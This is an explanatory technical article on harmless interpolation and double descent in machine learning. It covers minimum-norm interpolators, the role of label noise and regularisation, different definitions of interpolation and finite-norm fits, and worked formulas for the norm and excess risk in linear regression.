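# Harmless interpolation and multiple descent: fitting the training data exactly with a finite norm

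## Fitting the training data exactly, and the double-descent curve

Supervised machine learning fits a function, called the model, to labelled examples. Training adjusts numbers in the model, called parameters or weights, so that its outputs come close to the labels. The training loss is the average mismatch on those examples. The test loss is the average mismatch on new examples from the same source, which is what matters when using the model. An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly.

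Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly and still predict well. Statisticians had long regarded an exact fit as a warning sign, because real labels contain errors and a model that reproduces the labels reproduces the errors too. As model size increases, test loss often falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible. Interpolation means fitting the training data exactly or, more generally, reducing the training loss to its lowest possible value.

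### A linear model with more features than data points

A linear model is enough to show most of this. Take n data points, each with d features (measured numbers) and one label. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so it has d parameters, which form a vector w. Stack the data points as the rows of an n × d matrix X, and the labels as a vector y. The squared loss is

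L(w) = (1/n) ‖Xw − y‖²,

the average squared gap between prediction and label. The bars stand for the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. The norm of w itself, ‖w‖, says how large the weights are overall.

Squared loss is never negative, and it is zero only when Xw = y, meaning that the model reproduces every label. With fewer features than data points (d < n), this is a system of n equations in d unknowns, and it almost never has a solution when the labels are noisy. If d is at least n and X has full row rank, meaning that no data point's features are a weighted sum of the others', then X also has n independent columns. These columns span the n-dimensional space of possible label vectors, so some w solves Xw = y for any y, even if the labels are random. The rank condition is needed because if two data points have identical features but different labels, no linear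 model can reproduce both, however many features it has.

At d = n there is exactly one such w. When d > n there are infinitely many, because the null space of X then contains nonzero vectors v, which satisfy Xv = 0. Adding one of them to w changes no prediction on the training data, but it can greatly change predictions elsewhere. Suppose the only data point has features (1, 2) and label 5. The weights (5, 0), (1, 2) and (−95, 50) all fit it perfectly. For a new point with features (1, 0), they predict 5, 1 and −95.

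These solutions all have the same training loss, so which one we get depends on the training method. Gradient descent, the standard method, repeatedly moves w in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For squared loss, that direction is a combination of the rows of X, so if w starts at zero, it stays in the span of the data points. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, show that with a small enough step, w then converges to the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit with the smallest norm, which is (1, 2) in the example. If gradient descent starts instead from (2, −1), which is perpendicular to the data point, it ends at a different exact fit, (3, 1). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes more generally that zero training error does not determine a predictor without some rule for selecting one.

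Petersen and Zech also work through a small example of double descent. They take 18 evenly spaced points on a smooth curve, with no noise in the labels, and fit them with a weighted sum of randomly drawn functions, which serve as the features. With 2 functions the fit is very poor, and with 15 it captures the main shape of the curve. With 18 it passes through every point but swings wildly between them. With 40 it still passes through every point and approximates the curve best of the four. Both the error and the norm of the weights peak at 18 functions, where only one set of weights fits the points exactly.

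The second descent depends on which solutions the selection rule favours. One of the book's exercises replaces the random functions with sines and cosines, and the minimum-norm fit then need not approach the true curve, however many functions one adds. Shrinking the high-frequency functions before fitting fixes this, because the minimum-norm solution is then also smooth.

### From the U-shaped curve to double descent

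According to the classical bias-variance trade-off, test loss should trace a U as model size grows, with the best model at the bottom. A model with too few parameters cannot represent the pattern in the data (bias), while one with too many fits the peculiarities of its training sample and would have come out quite differently on another sample (variance). In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) quote a standard textbook's corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

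Neural networks were already a poor match for this picture. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Chiyuan Zhang and co-workers, 2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones and leaving the training settings unchanged. The networks fit the random labels perfectly, but their error on new images was 90 per cent, the same as guessing. Networks of the same kind do well when trained on the true labels, so a measure of what a network can fit could not explain why it predicts well.

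Belkin and colleagues then plotted the whole curve. Their main experiment used a linear model on top of random Fourier features, which are N randomly chosen wave functions of the input that stay fixed. This is the linear model above with d = N. They fitted 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection with squared loss, taking the minimum-norm solution wherever there was more than one. They plotted training loss, test loss and the norm of the weights against N, measuring test loss both as squared loss and as the share of digits misclassified. The test loss followed the textbook U up to a peak at N = 10,000, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Beyond the peak, the test loss fell below the bottom of the U. The norm also peaked at N = 10,000 and then declined. They based their explanation on this decline, arguing that more features make exact fits with smaller norms and smoother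 functions available. They found similar curves on photographs, house numbers, speech and newsgroup text.

They also saw the double-descent shape in neural networks with one hidden layer, again with squared loss, on 4,000 MNIST digits. The peak was near 40,000 parameters, ten times the number of digits, because the network has ten outputs to match for every digit. By the same count, an exact fit to ImageNet, a standard collection of about a million pictures in a thousand classes, may take around a billion parameters, so a network with more parameters than pictures is not necessarily past the threshold. The paper's curves for random forests (averages of many decision trees) are weaker evidence than the rest, because their horizontal axis shows leaves per tree up to the exact fit and the number of trees after it. The second descent therefore comes from averaging more trees, not from enlarging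 one.

Belkin and colleagues named double descent, but others had seen it before. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trace similar behaviour back to Manfred Opper's 1995 work. Their contribution was to look for it in the networks that practitioners were using: ResNet18s (a common image network), five-layer convolutional networks, and Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The image data were CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and the Transformers translated German into English and English into French. The training loss was mostly cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. They plotted test loss for translation and, for images, test error (the share of new cases misclassified) against network width.

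The peak also appeared when training time or dataset size varied. For a large network of fixed size, test error could fall, rise and fall again during training. With the network and training procedure fixed, more data could increase test error. Transformers of certain sizes did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000, because the larger dataset had raised the interpolation threshold to their size. To cover these cases, Nakkiran and colleagues defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of samples on which it reaches roughly zero training error. They conjectured that the peak occurs when this number is close to the size of the dataset. They had no principled way to decide what counts as "roughly zero" and used an error of 0.1.

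### Label noise, regularisation and early stopping

Label noise sharpens the peak. Nakkiran and colleagues added noise by giving each training image a wrong label with a fixed probability, typically 10 or 20 per cent. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold, and as they added noise the plateau grew into a peak. Their intuition, supported by theory for linear models, is that effectively only one solution fits the data at the threshold, and making it fit a few wrong labels ruins its predictions everywhere else. A larger network has many solutions that fit, and training can find one that fits the wrong labels with less damage to its other predictions.

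The peak can also appear without added noise, as it did for networks on CIFAR-100 and in the noiseless 18-point example above. Nakkiran and colleagues think the cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model family can express, and that label noise is one convenient way to create it. Double descent over training time seems to depend more on noise. It appeared in none of the noise-free settings where they checked for it, and in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) it vanished once the experimenters removed the label noise.

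A recent experiment suggests that much of the peak comes from the particular solution that training picks. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise and reproduced the peak in test cross-entropy. They then averaged the predicted probabilities of eight noisy training runs, each of which samples plausible weights instead of settling on one best set. The averaged predictor had no pronounced peak at the same widths. The difference was larger with entirely random labels. Near the threshold, the individual networks had an average test loss of 8.66, while the averaged predictor's loss stayed at 2.30, the same as from giving all ten classes equal probability.

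Regularisation, meaning any method that constrains the fit, can also remove the peak. The most common form adds a penalty on the squared norm of the weights to the training loss. This is called ridge regression in linear regression and usually weight decay in neural networks. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, ridge regression with the best penalty never gets worse as the model grows, even in settings where the unpenalised fit has a peak. An untuned penalty may only move the peak. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay moved the threshold to larger models in experiments on arithmetic with noisy labels.

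Early stopping, which halts training once the error on held-out data stops improving, usually works too, because the model never fits the training data exactly. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, where a peak remained even with the best stopping time. Stopping early is also not always better when labels are noisy. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse an exactly solvable classification problem with noisy labels. They find that test error is lowest partway through training in one regime, but in another it keeps falling until the model has fit every wrong label.

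Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and suggest that routine regularisation may be the reason. They still value it as a test case for general theories of why large models predict well, which is a more defensible reason to study it than its practical importance.

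### Two kinds of perfect fit

The two founding sets of experiments differ in a way that is easy to overlook. Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, where ordinary finite weights bring the training loss to exactly zero. The image networks of Nakkiran and colleagues used cross-entropy, which is zero only if the model gives every correct class a probability of exactly 1, and no finite weights produce that. Such a network can classify every training image correctly, and Nakkiran and colleagues located their threshold by training error for images, but its training loss can go on shrinking towards zero while the weights grow. (Their Transformers are a partial exception. They trained these with label smoothing, which sets the target probability a little below 1, and a finite output can hit such a target.)

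Liu, Cai and Li (2025) argue in *Understanding Overparametrization in Survival Models through Interpolation* that this difference determines how visible the second descent is. They study survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death or relapse. On their account, the test loss falls clearly after the peak when finite weights attain the lowest training loss, but the second descent is weak or absent when the weights must grow without limit. The image experiments do not obviously agree. Nakkiran and colleagues trained with cross-entropy and saw a clear second descent in test error, though not in test loss, and Cheng and Spiegel saw one in the test cross-entropy itself. It is therefore unclear whether it matters that finite weights reach the perfect fit.

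## Zero training loss and a finite solution: the definitions told apart

Whether a finite perfect fit matters for double descent depends on which of three easily confused conditions counts as a perfect fit. The training loss has an infimum of zero if, for every positive number, some weights bring the loss below it. Finite weights attain that infimum if their loss is exactly zero. The solution has a bounded norm if the norm of those weights stays within one fixed limit at every model size d, or at every sample size n.

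The training loss can have an infimum of zero that no finite weights attain. *Convex Analysis at Infinity* (Dudík, Schapire and Telgarsky, 2022) gives the simplest example, eˣ, which approaches zero as x decreases but is not zero at any x. Even if finite weights attain the infimum for every dataset, the norm required may grow without bound from one dataset to the next.

### One dataset under four losses

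A linear classifier with labels +1 and −1 gives a data point x the score w·x and predicts the sign of that score. The margin of a point with label y is m = y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose a vector u of norm 1 gives every training point a margin of exactly 0.1. The weights w = tu then have norm t and give every point a margin of 0.1t.

The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is ln(1 + e^(−m)) for each point. Setting it equal to a small number ε and solving for t gives

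t = 10 ln(1/(e^ε − 1)),

or roughly 10 ln(1/ε). A loss of 0.01 needs a norm of about 46, and a loss of one in a million needs about 138. Every further factor of ten costs another 23, and no finite norm brings the loss to zero. A direction with a larger margin would reach the same loss with a smaller norm, but that norm would also grow without limit as ε shrinks.

Squared loss is zero at t = 10, where every score is exactly +1 or −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is also zero at t = 10 and stays zero for larger t.

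Cross-entropy with smoothed labels also has a finite solution. With a target of 0.9 for the correct class, the loss is −0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to that class. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the logit is ln 9, about 2.2, and the norm is about 22. This minimum is 0.325, the entropy of the target, so interpolation cannot be defined as zero loss for a loss like this.

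Rounding can make a very small loss appear to be zero. In double-precision arithmetic, 1 + e^(−m) rounds to 1 once m exceeds about 37. A naive program therefore returns a logistic loss of exactly zero at a norm of 370, although the true loss is still positive.

### Different meanings of "interpolation"

The norm needed to interpolate this dataset depends on which of three definitions in current use is meant. Along u, matching the labels requires a norm of 10, while any positive norm classifies every point correctly. No finite norm reaches the infimum of the logistic loss.

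In regression, interpolation usually means matching the labels, and some work on classification keeps this definition. *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs* (2023) compares two linear classifiers. One is the minimum-norm solution of w·xᵢ = yᵢ for all i, so every margin is exactly 1. The other is the hard-margin support vector machine, which has the smallest weights for which every margin is at least 1. Matching the labels is the stricter requirement, but the two solutions can coincide in overparameterised models. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) gives an example in which they coincide when every training point is a support vector, meaning that its margin is exactly 1. It also shows that the same minimum-norm solution can predict classes well but numerical values badly.

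Papers on neural-network classifiers often use "interpolation" to mean zero training error. *Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (2023) describes an interpolating classifier as one that makes no training errors, but its formal condition is on the loss. For every ε > 0, there must be weights with training loss ε within a distance g(ε) of the starting point, where g increases as ε shrinks. In the example above, starting from zero, g(ε) is about 10 ln(1/ε). The condition does not require any weights to attain the infimum, and g bounds the norm needed to reach each level of loss.

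A misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69, so if the average loss over n training points is below 0.69/n, the classifier makes no training errors. But a classifier can make no training errors and still have a large loss, as the one above does at t = 1, where its loss is 0.64.

*Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) introduces flooding, a training method based on this gap. Flooding replaces the training loss J with |J − b| + b, for a small positive b that the user chooses. Gradient descent then lowers J when it is above b and raises it when it is below. Any weights with J = b minimise the new objective, so a problem that had no finite solution now has some. With b = 0.01, the weights of norm 46 in the example are one such solution.

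In work on optimisation, interpolation can also mean that a single set of weights minimises the loss on every training example at once. *Convergence Conditions for Stochastic Line Search Based Optimization of Over-parametrized Models* (2024) requires every minimiser of the total loss to minimise each individual loss too. It also assumes that a minimiser exists, which excludes logistic loss on separable data. Ordinary least squares with noisy labels and fewer features than data points has a finite minimiser, but it does not meet the first requirement because that minimiser does not fit each data point as well as possible. *Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026) also starts from the idea of a common minimiser, but its analysis relies on a gradient condition that can hold without one.

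### Where the lowest loss lies

For linear models, one can sort the common losses by whether their infimum is zero and whether finite weights attain it.

| | Finite weights attain the infimum | No finite weights attain it |
|---|---|---|
| Infimum is zero | Squared loss when X has full row rank; hinge loss on separable data | Logistic loss on separable data |
| Infimum is positive | Squared loss when no weights match every label; hinge loss on non-separable data; logistic loss when the classes overlap; cross-entropy with smoothed labels | Poisson loss with some zero and some positive counts, when X has full row rank; logistic loss when a linear rule separates only some of the points |

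The Poisson loss is used for counts. The model predicts a mean of e^s, where s is its score, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability this gives to the observed count. For a count of 2, the best prediction is a mean of 2, where the loss is 1.31. For a count of 0, the loss is e^s, which falls towards zero as s goes to minus infinity. A single zero count therefore rules out a finite solution if the model can lower that count's score without changing the other scores. Any positive counts keep the infimum of the training loss above zero.

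Correia, Guimarães and Zylkin (2019), in *Verifying the existence of maximum likelihood estimates for generalized linear models*, state the exact condition for a class of models that includes logistic and Poisson regression. Take the labels of a two-class problem to be 0 and 1. There is no finite solution exactly when some nonzero direction γ in the space of weights has these properties:

- xᵢ·γ = 0 for every label strictly between the smallest and largest possible values
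- xᵢ·γ ≥ 0 for every label at the largest possible value, which is 1 for classes and does not exist for counts
- xᵢ·γ ≤ 0 for every label of 0.

Moving the weights along such a direction γ never raises the loss on any data point and keeps lowering it on at least one. If no such direction exists, every direction eventually raises the loss on some point without limit, and the minimum is at finite weights. Smoothed labels all lie strictly between 0 and 1, so γ would have to leave every score unchanged. The theorem assumes that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, so it does not cover d > n. For overparameterised models, γ must also satisfy xᵢ·γ ≠ 0 for at least one data point.

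The condition also shows why non-separable data do not always have a finite logistic solution. For example, a model with a single weight and no constant term might be fitted to three points with features 1, 0 and 0 and labels +1, +1 and −1. The last two points have a score of zero whatever the weight, so each has a loss of ln 2. The loss on the first point falls towards zero as the weight grows. The average loss therefore has an infimum of about 0.46 that no finite weight attains, which statisticians call quasi-complete separation.

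Some objectives don't belong in the table because they have no finite infimum. One is the gamma pseudo-likelihood, which economists use to model health-care costs and international trade. Correia and colleagues show that its loss on an observation of zero falls without limit as the score goes to minus infinity.

An optimiser returns finite numbers even when there is no solution, so its output may not reveal the problem. Correia and colleagues warn that it may fail to converge or settle on wrong values, and they quote the statistician Geyer, "no one knows how much applied statistics is garbage because of this". They trace research on the problem back to Haberman's work on frequency tables in 1973 and 1974. Liu and colleagues write that the regression literature had left implicit the distinction between interpolation and finite-norm interpolation. That may be fair for research on double descent,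 but statisticians had the underlying distinction decades earlier. The newer part of their 2025 paper is the proposed link to the second descent.

Growing weights also do not guarantee that the loss approaches its infimum. Dudík and colleagues give the example e^(−a) + (b − a)², whose infimum is zero. The function approaches zero along a = b = t as t grows. It approaches 1 along a = t + 1, b = t, even though the limiting direction is the same, and it grows without limit along a = 2t, b = t.

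### Bounded weights and bounded outputs

The result for logistic loss extends from linear models to neural networks whose training outputs vary continuously with the weights, as they do in standard networks. On any closed bounded set of weights, such as a ball including its boundary, a continuous function has a largest and a smallest value, so some number B limits the absolute value of every training output. The logistic loss on each point is then at least ln(1 + e^(−B)), which is positive. So if the infimum of the loss over all weights is zero, any sequence of weights whose loss approaches zero must eventually leave every bounded set.

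The formula for the logistic loss shows that finite weights cannot make it zero. Moreover, any fixed bound on the weights keeps the loss at least a fixed amount above zero, whichever weights within the bound are chosen. The same argument applies to other losses that approach their infimum only as some output goes to infinity.

The restriction also guarantees that a minimum exists inside the set, which can be misleading. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) restricts every weight of a network with one hidden layer to lie between −1 and 1, then uses the same fact about continuous functions to prove that some network minimises the logistic loss. That minimum is only the lowest loss within those bounds, and for separable data it is above the infimum over all weights. *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in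 Neural Approximation* (2026) also confines the weights to a cube, but its estimator only has to come within 1/n of the lowest squared loss, where n is the sample size. Such an approximate minimiser is enough for many statistical purposes.

The converse of the boundedness argument is false. A loss can have its minimum at ordinary finite outputs and still have no finite solution, because of how the network turns weights into outputs. Lim, Michałek and Qi (2019), in *Best k-layer neural network approximations*, construct an example with squared loss. Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, with the activation max(0, z) at the hidden units. The training data are these six points:

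| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| (2, 0) | (−4, 0) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

They give a sequence of weights, indexed by k, that fits four of the points exactly. On the other two, (1, 0) and (2, 0), the second output is 1/k and 2/k instead of zero. The total squared error is 5/k², which tends to zero as k increases, while the largest weights grow in proportion to k. They also prove that no finite weights fit all six points. An exact fit would require the second layer to be invertible, so the first five points would have to lie on a line in the hidden layer, with the last two gaps twice as long as the first two. Equally spaced inputs cannot produce that pattern in this network.

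With a third hidden unit, finite weights can fit the data exactly. For an input (a, b), let the hidden units compute h₁ = max(0, −a), h₂ = max(0, a) and h₃ = max(0, b). The outputs h₁ − 2h₂ + 2h₃ and h₃ then match all six targets. So the infimum of the loss is zero with two or more hidden units, but finite weights attain it only with three or more. The network has 12 weights with two hidden units and 17 with three. The choice of loss cannot explain this difference, because both cases use squared loss.

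Lim and colleagues also show that such failures need not be rare. For some networks with sigmoid or hyperbolic tangent activations, and some inputs, a whole region of possible targets has no best finite fit. The table above therefore covers only linear models, and any prediction of the shape of a neural network's test curve from the loss alone is less reliable.

### Two formal definitions

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Liu and colleagues define interpolation as follows (Definition 3.1). Let L(θ) be the training loss of a model with d parameters θ. The interpolation threshold is

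d* = argmin over d of [ inf of L(θ) over θ in ℝᵈ ],

meaning the smallest d at which the infimum is as low as it ever gets. The model admits interpolation if d* is finite.

They describe this in words as the point where the training loss "attains its infimum", but the formula does not require any finite θ to attain it. Their results follow the formula, since they show that one survival model admits interpolation while noting that no finite parameters reach the infimum except in a trivial case.

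The definition also compares a family of models only with itself. If every feature after the tenth is always zero, linear regression stops improving by d = 10, so it admits interpolation even if it fits the labels poorly.

Finite-norm interpolation (Definition 3.2) uses the same formula with the parameters confined to a box:

d_F* = argmin over d of [ inf of L(θ) over θ in [−M, M]ᵈ ], for some M > 0.

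The model admits finite-norm interpolation if d_F* is finite. But the formula only compares the lowest losses inside the box at different values of d with each other, not with the infimum of the loss over all parameters.

A logistic model can therefore satisfy the definition of finite-norm interpolation at a loss well above its infimum of zero. For example, if the data have one feature, equal to 0.1 times the label, and M = 10, the best weight in the box is 10, which gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313. If we add parameters that have no effect on the output, the lowest loss in the box is 0.313 for every d, so d_F* = 1 and the model admits finite-norm interpolation.

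If each new parameter instead multiplies another copy of the feature, the definition gives the opposite answer. With d weights each equal to 10, the margin is d and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−d)), which is already below 0.00005 at d = 10. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so the model does not admit finite-norm interpolation for any M. The two cases have the same loss function and differ only in what the extra parameters do. Widening a neural network is usually more like adding copies, so the definition may well give the intended answer for the survival networks in the paper, but the reason would be that extra width allows larger outputs from weights of limited size.

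The proofs in the paper use a better criterion. They start from L*, the infimum of the loss without a box, and show that the norm of the last layer's weights must grow without limit as the loss approaches L*, so no finite weights attain it. One could repair Definition 3.2 by requiring the lowest loss in some box to equal the lowest loss the model family can approach at any size with any weights. The box would then be unnecessary, because any finite set of weights fits inside a large enough one. Finite-norm interpolation would mean that some finite set of weights attains the lowest possible loss, which is the most useful meaning of the term.

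### When the norm stays bounded

If each of d weights is limited to size M, the Euclidean norm can still be as large as M√d. With M = 1, that is 100 at d = 10,000 and 1,000 at d = 1,000,000. Fitting the data exactly can force the norm to grow in this way. Suppose that each of n data points has one feature of its own, equal to 1, and that all its other features are zero. The only weights that match labels of +1 and −1 are the labels themselves. These weights stay within the limit M = 1 however large n is, but their norm is √n.

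A bounded norm is much easier to get when the dataset is fixed and only the model grows. If finite weights already attain the lowest possible loss, any added features can be given zero weight, which leaves the fit and the norm unchanged. The smallest norm that achieves the fit therefore cannot increase, as long as the model keeps the old features at their old scale.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) studies networks with one input and one hidden layer, and measures a function by the smallest norm of the weights that can represent it with unlimited hidden units. This norm depends mainly on how much the function's slope changes in total. For one set of ten points, the smallest norm of an exact fit is 4.35, and the paper fits the points with networks of 20 and 100 hidden units. Adding hidden units allows more curves through the points but doesn't raise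 that minimum.

A larger dataset is harder to fit exactly under a fixed limit on the norm, because there are more labels to match. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) therefore lets the limit depend on n, the number of data points. It considers all linear predictors with zero training loss whose norm is at most α times that of the minimum-norm interpolator. In the paper's setting, the worst of these predictors has an expected test loss of at most α² times the lowest achievable, in the limit where the number of uninformative features goes to infinity first and then n does. In that limit, an exact fit with a norm 10 per cent above the minimum has an expected test loss at most 21 per cent above the lowest achievable.

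## The norm of the fitted solution in linear regression

In linear regression, how large the weights must be to fit the training data exactly depends strongly on the number of features. In the simplest setting, their squared norm equals the avoidable part of the test loss, and we can calculate it exactly.

### Why gradient descent finds the smallest exact fit

Write r = y − Xw for the residuals, the gaps between labels and predictions. For squared loss, each step of gradient descent replaces w with

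w + tXᵀr,

where the small positive number t sets the step length. Because weights that start at zero stay in the span of the data points, we can write them as w = Xᵀa for some vector a.

The same step replaces the residuals r with (I − tXXᵀ)r. The n × n matrix XXᵀ contains the dot products between data points, and when X has full row rank, all the eigenvalues μ₁, …, μₙ of XXᵀ are positive. Each step multiplies the residual along the i-th eigenvector by 1 − tμᵢ. In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) take t to be at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, so every factor is at least 0 and below 1. The residuals then shrink to zero, most slowly along the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

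The limit therefore fits every label and still has the form Xᵀa. Substituting this into Xw = y gives XXᵀa = y, so a = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and the limit is

ŵ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

Any other exact fit equals ŵ + v for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Such a v is perpendicular to every data point, and hence to ŵ, so by Pythagoras ‖ŵ + v‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖v‖². Therefore ŵ is the minimum-norm interpolator. In the earlier example, with one data point (1, 2) and label 5, XXᵀ is 5 and the formula gives (1, 2) × 5/5 = (1, 2).

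Ridge regression leads to the same solution. With a penalty λ > 0, it minimises L(w) + λ‖w‖², and its solution is

w_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y.

As λ shrinks to zero, the extra term disappears and w_λ tends to ŵ. In the example, w_λ is (1, 2) × 5/(5 + λ), which predicts 4.17 for the training point at λ = 1 and 4.99 at λ = 0.01. Setting λ to exactly zero from the start would leave infinitely many solutions, but letting it shrink to zero selects the one with the smallest norm. Because ŵ is the limit of ridge regression as the penalty vanishes, statisticians also call it the "ridgeless" estimator.

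Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, point out that gradient descent reaches the same exact fit with any strictly convex loss, not only squared loss, provided the loss on each data point is zero when the prediction equals the label. They infer that the choice of loss is unlikely to affect how well a classifier predicts. This inference does not cover logistic loss, which is never zero at finite weights.

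A neural network behaves approximately like this linear model if training moves its weights only slightly from where they started, because its outputs then change almost linearly with the weights. Hastie and colleagues explain that gradient descent then finds the exact fit that requires the least movement, so the relevant norm is the distance from the starting weights. They caution that this holds only in that "lazy" regime. Networks that learn their own features during training fall outside it.

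### The expected norm when the labels are pure noise

The formula for ŵ gives its squared norm as

‖ŵ‖² = yᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (u₁·y)²/μ₁ + … + (uₙ·y)²/μₙ,

where u₁, …, uₙ are the eigenvectors of XXᵀ, each of length 1. A small eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of the data points nearly cancels out. If the same combination of the labels does not cancel, the weights have to be large.

For example, the data points (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), with labels 1 and −1, have only one exact fit, (1, −20), whose squared norm is 401. Adding a third feature, equal to 0 for the first point and 1 for the second, changes the smallest exact fit to about (1, −0.20, −1.98), with a squared norm of 4.96. The norm falls because the fit no longer needs a large weight on the second feature, where the points differ by only 0.1.

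To find the typical size of ‖ŵ‖², suppose that the features are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the labels be pure noise with mean 0 and variance s, independent of the features. The average of ‖ŵ‖² over the labels is then s times the sum of the diagonal entries of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. The i-th diagonal entry is 1/Dᵢ, where Dᵢ is the squared distance from data point i to the span of the other n − 1 points.

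Rotate the coordinates so that this span fills the first n − 1 axes. The distance then depends only on the remaining d − n + 1 coordinates of point i, which are still independent standard Gaussians. So Dᵢ is a sum of k = d − n + 1 squared standard Gaussians, a chi-squared variable with k degrees of freedom. The mean of its reciprocal is 1/(k − 2) when k is above 2 and infinite when k is 1 or 2. Adding up the n entries gives

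E‖ŵ‖² = s · n/(d − n − 1) when d > n + 1.

With fewer features than data points, gradient descent from zero goes to the ordinary least-squares solution (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The same argument applies to the d columns of X instead of its n rows, and gives

E‖ŵ‖² = s · d/(n − d − 1) when d < n − 1.

With 100 data points and a noise variance of 1, the expected squared norm rises from about 1.02 at 50 features to 10 at 90 features and 98 at 98 features. Beyond the threshold, it falls from 100 at 102 features to 11.1 at 110, 1.01 at 200 and 0.11 at 1,000.

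At d = 99, 100 and 101, the expectation is infinite, although the norm is finite with probability one. For d = 101, each Dᵢ has two degrees of freedom and falls below a small number ε with probability about ε/2. Its reciprocal therefore exceeds a thousand about once in 2,000 draws, and a million about once in two million. Each tenfold range of large values contributes about the same amount to the mean, so the mean is infinite. An experiment at any of these values of d gives a finite average, but a few extreme datasets dominate it.

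These numbers are also the expected excess risk, meaning the expected loss on new data minus the lowest value any predictor could achieve. When the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, fixed weights w have an excess risk of ‖w − w*‖², where w* is the best choice of weights. For pure noise the best prediction is always zero, so w* = 0 and the excess risk is ‖w‖². The test loss peaks at the threshold because fitting the noise there requires very large weights, which multiply the features of every new data point.

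Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derive this peak from an exact formula for any sample size, and credit the part below the threshold to Breiman and Freedman (1983). *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) restates the theorem as well known, and notes that the Gaussian features it assumes amount to white noise and often have little practical use. The Gaussian assumption matters less than this suggests, at least for large datasets, because Hastie and colleagues prove the limiting version for independent features with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite moment of order slightly above four.

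### What changes when there is a signal

Now let each label be x·w* plus noise of variance s, and write r² for ‖w*‖², the strength of the signal. Past the threshold, ŵ is the sum of two parts. One fits the noise, exactly as before. The other is the projection of w* onto the span of the data points, which has only n dimensions out of d. On average the projection keeps a share n/d of the squared length of w* and loses the rest. The expected squared norm and the expected excess risk are then

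norm: r² · n/d + s · n/(d − n − 1)

risk: r² · (1 − n/d) + s · n/(d − n − 1).

The noise adds the same amount to the norm and the risk. The part of the signal that the fit captures adds to the norm, and the rest adds to the risk. Below the threshold, least squares captures all of the signal on average, so the risk comes only from noise, while the norm also includes r².

For 100 data points, noise variance 1 and a signal of r² = 4, the formulas give these expected values:

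| Features | Squared norm, noise only | Squared norm, with signal | Excess risk, with signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 5.02 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 3.71 |

Always predicting zero gives an excess risk of 4 here. The model with 1,000 features has by far the smallest norm in the table, but its excess risk is only slightly below 4 because it has lost nine tenths of the signal.

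Hastie and colleagues work out the shape of this curve as n and d grow with their ratio d/n fixed. If the signal is no stronger than the noise (r² ≤ s), the risk falls all the way past the threshold, but never below that of predicting zero. A stronger signal produces a dip at

d/n = √(r²/s) / (√(r²/s) − 1),

which is 2 in the example, and then the risk climbs back towards r². In neither case is the second descent deep enough to beat the best smaller model. Ridge regression with the best penalty also has a lower risk than the minimum-norm interpolator at every ratio.

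In the second descent, the risk can fall below that of any smaller model if the extra features bring new information. Belkin, Hsu and Xu suppose that the label depends on 100 features and the model uses a random selection of them, so the features it leaves out act as additional noise. In their example, with 40 data points, a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, the formula gives an excess risk of 1 with no features, 1.68 with 20 and 0.63 with all 100. If someone who knew the true weights added the most useful features first, the lowest risk would occur at or below 40 features. So whether the best model is past the threshold depends partly on the order in which features are added.

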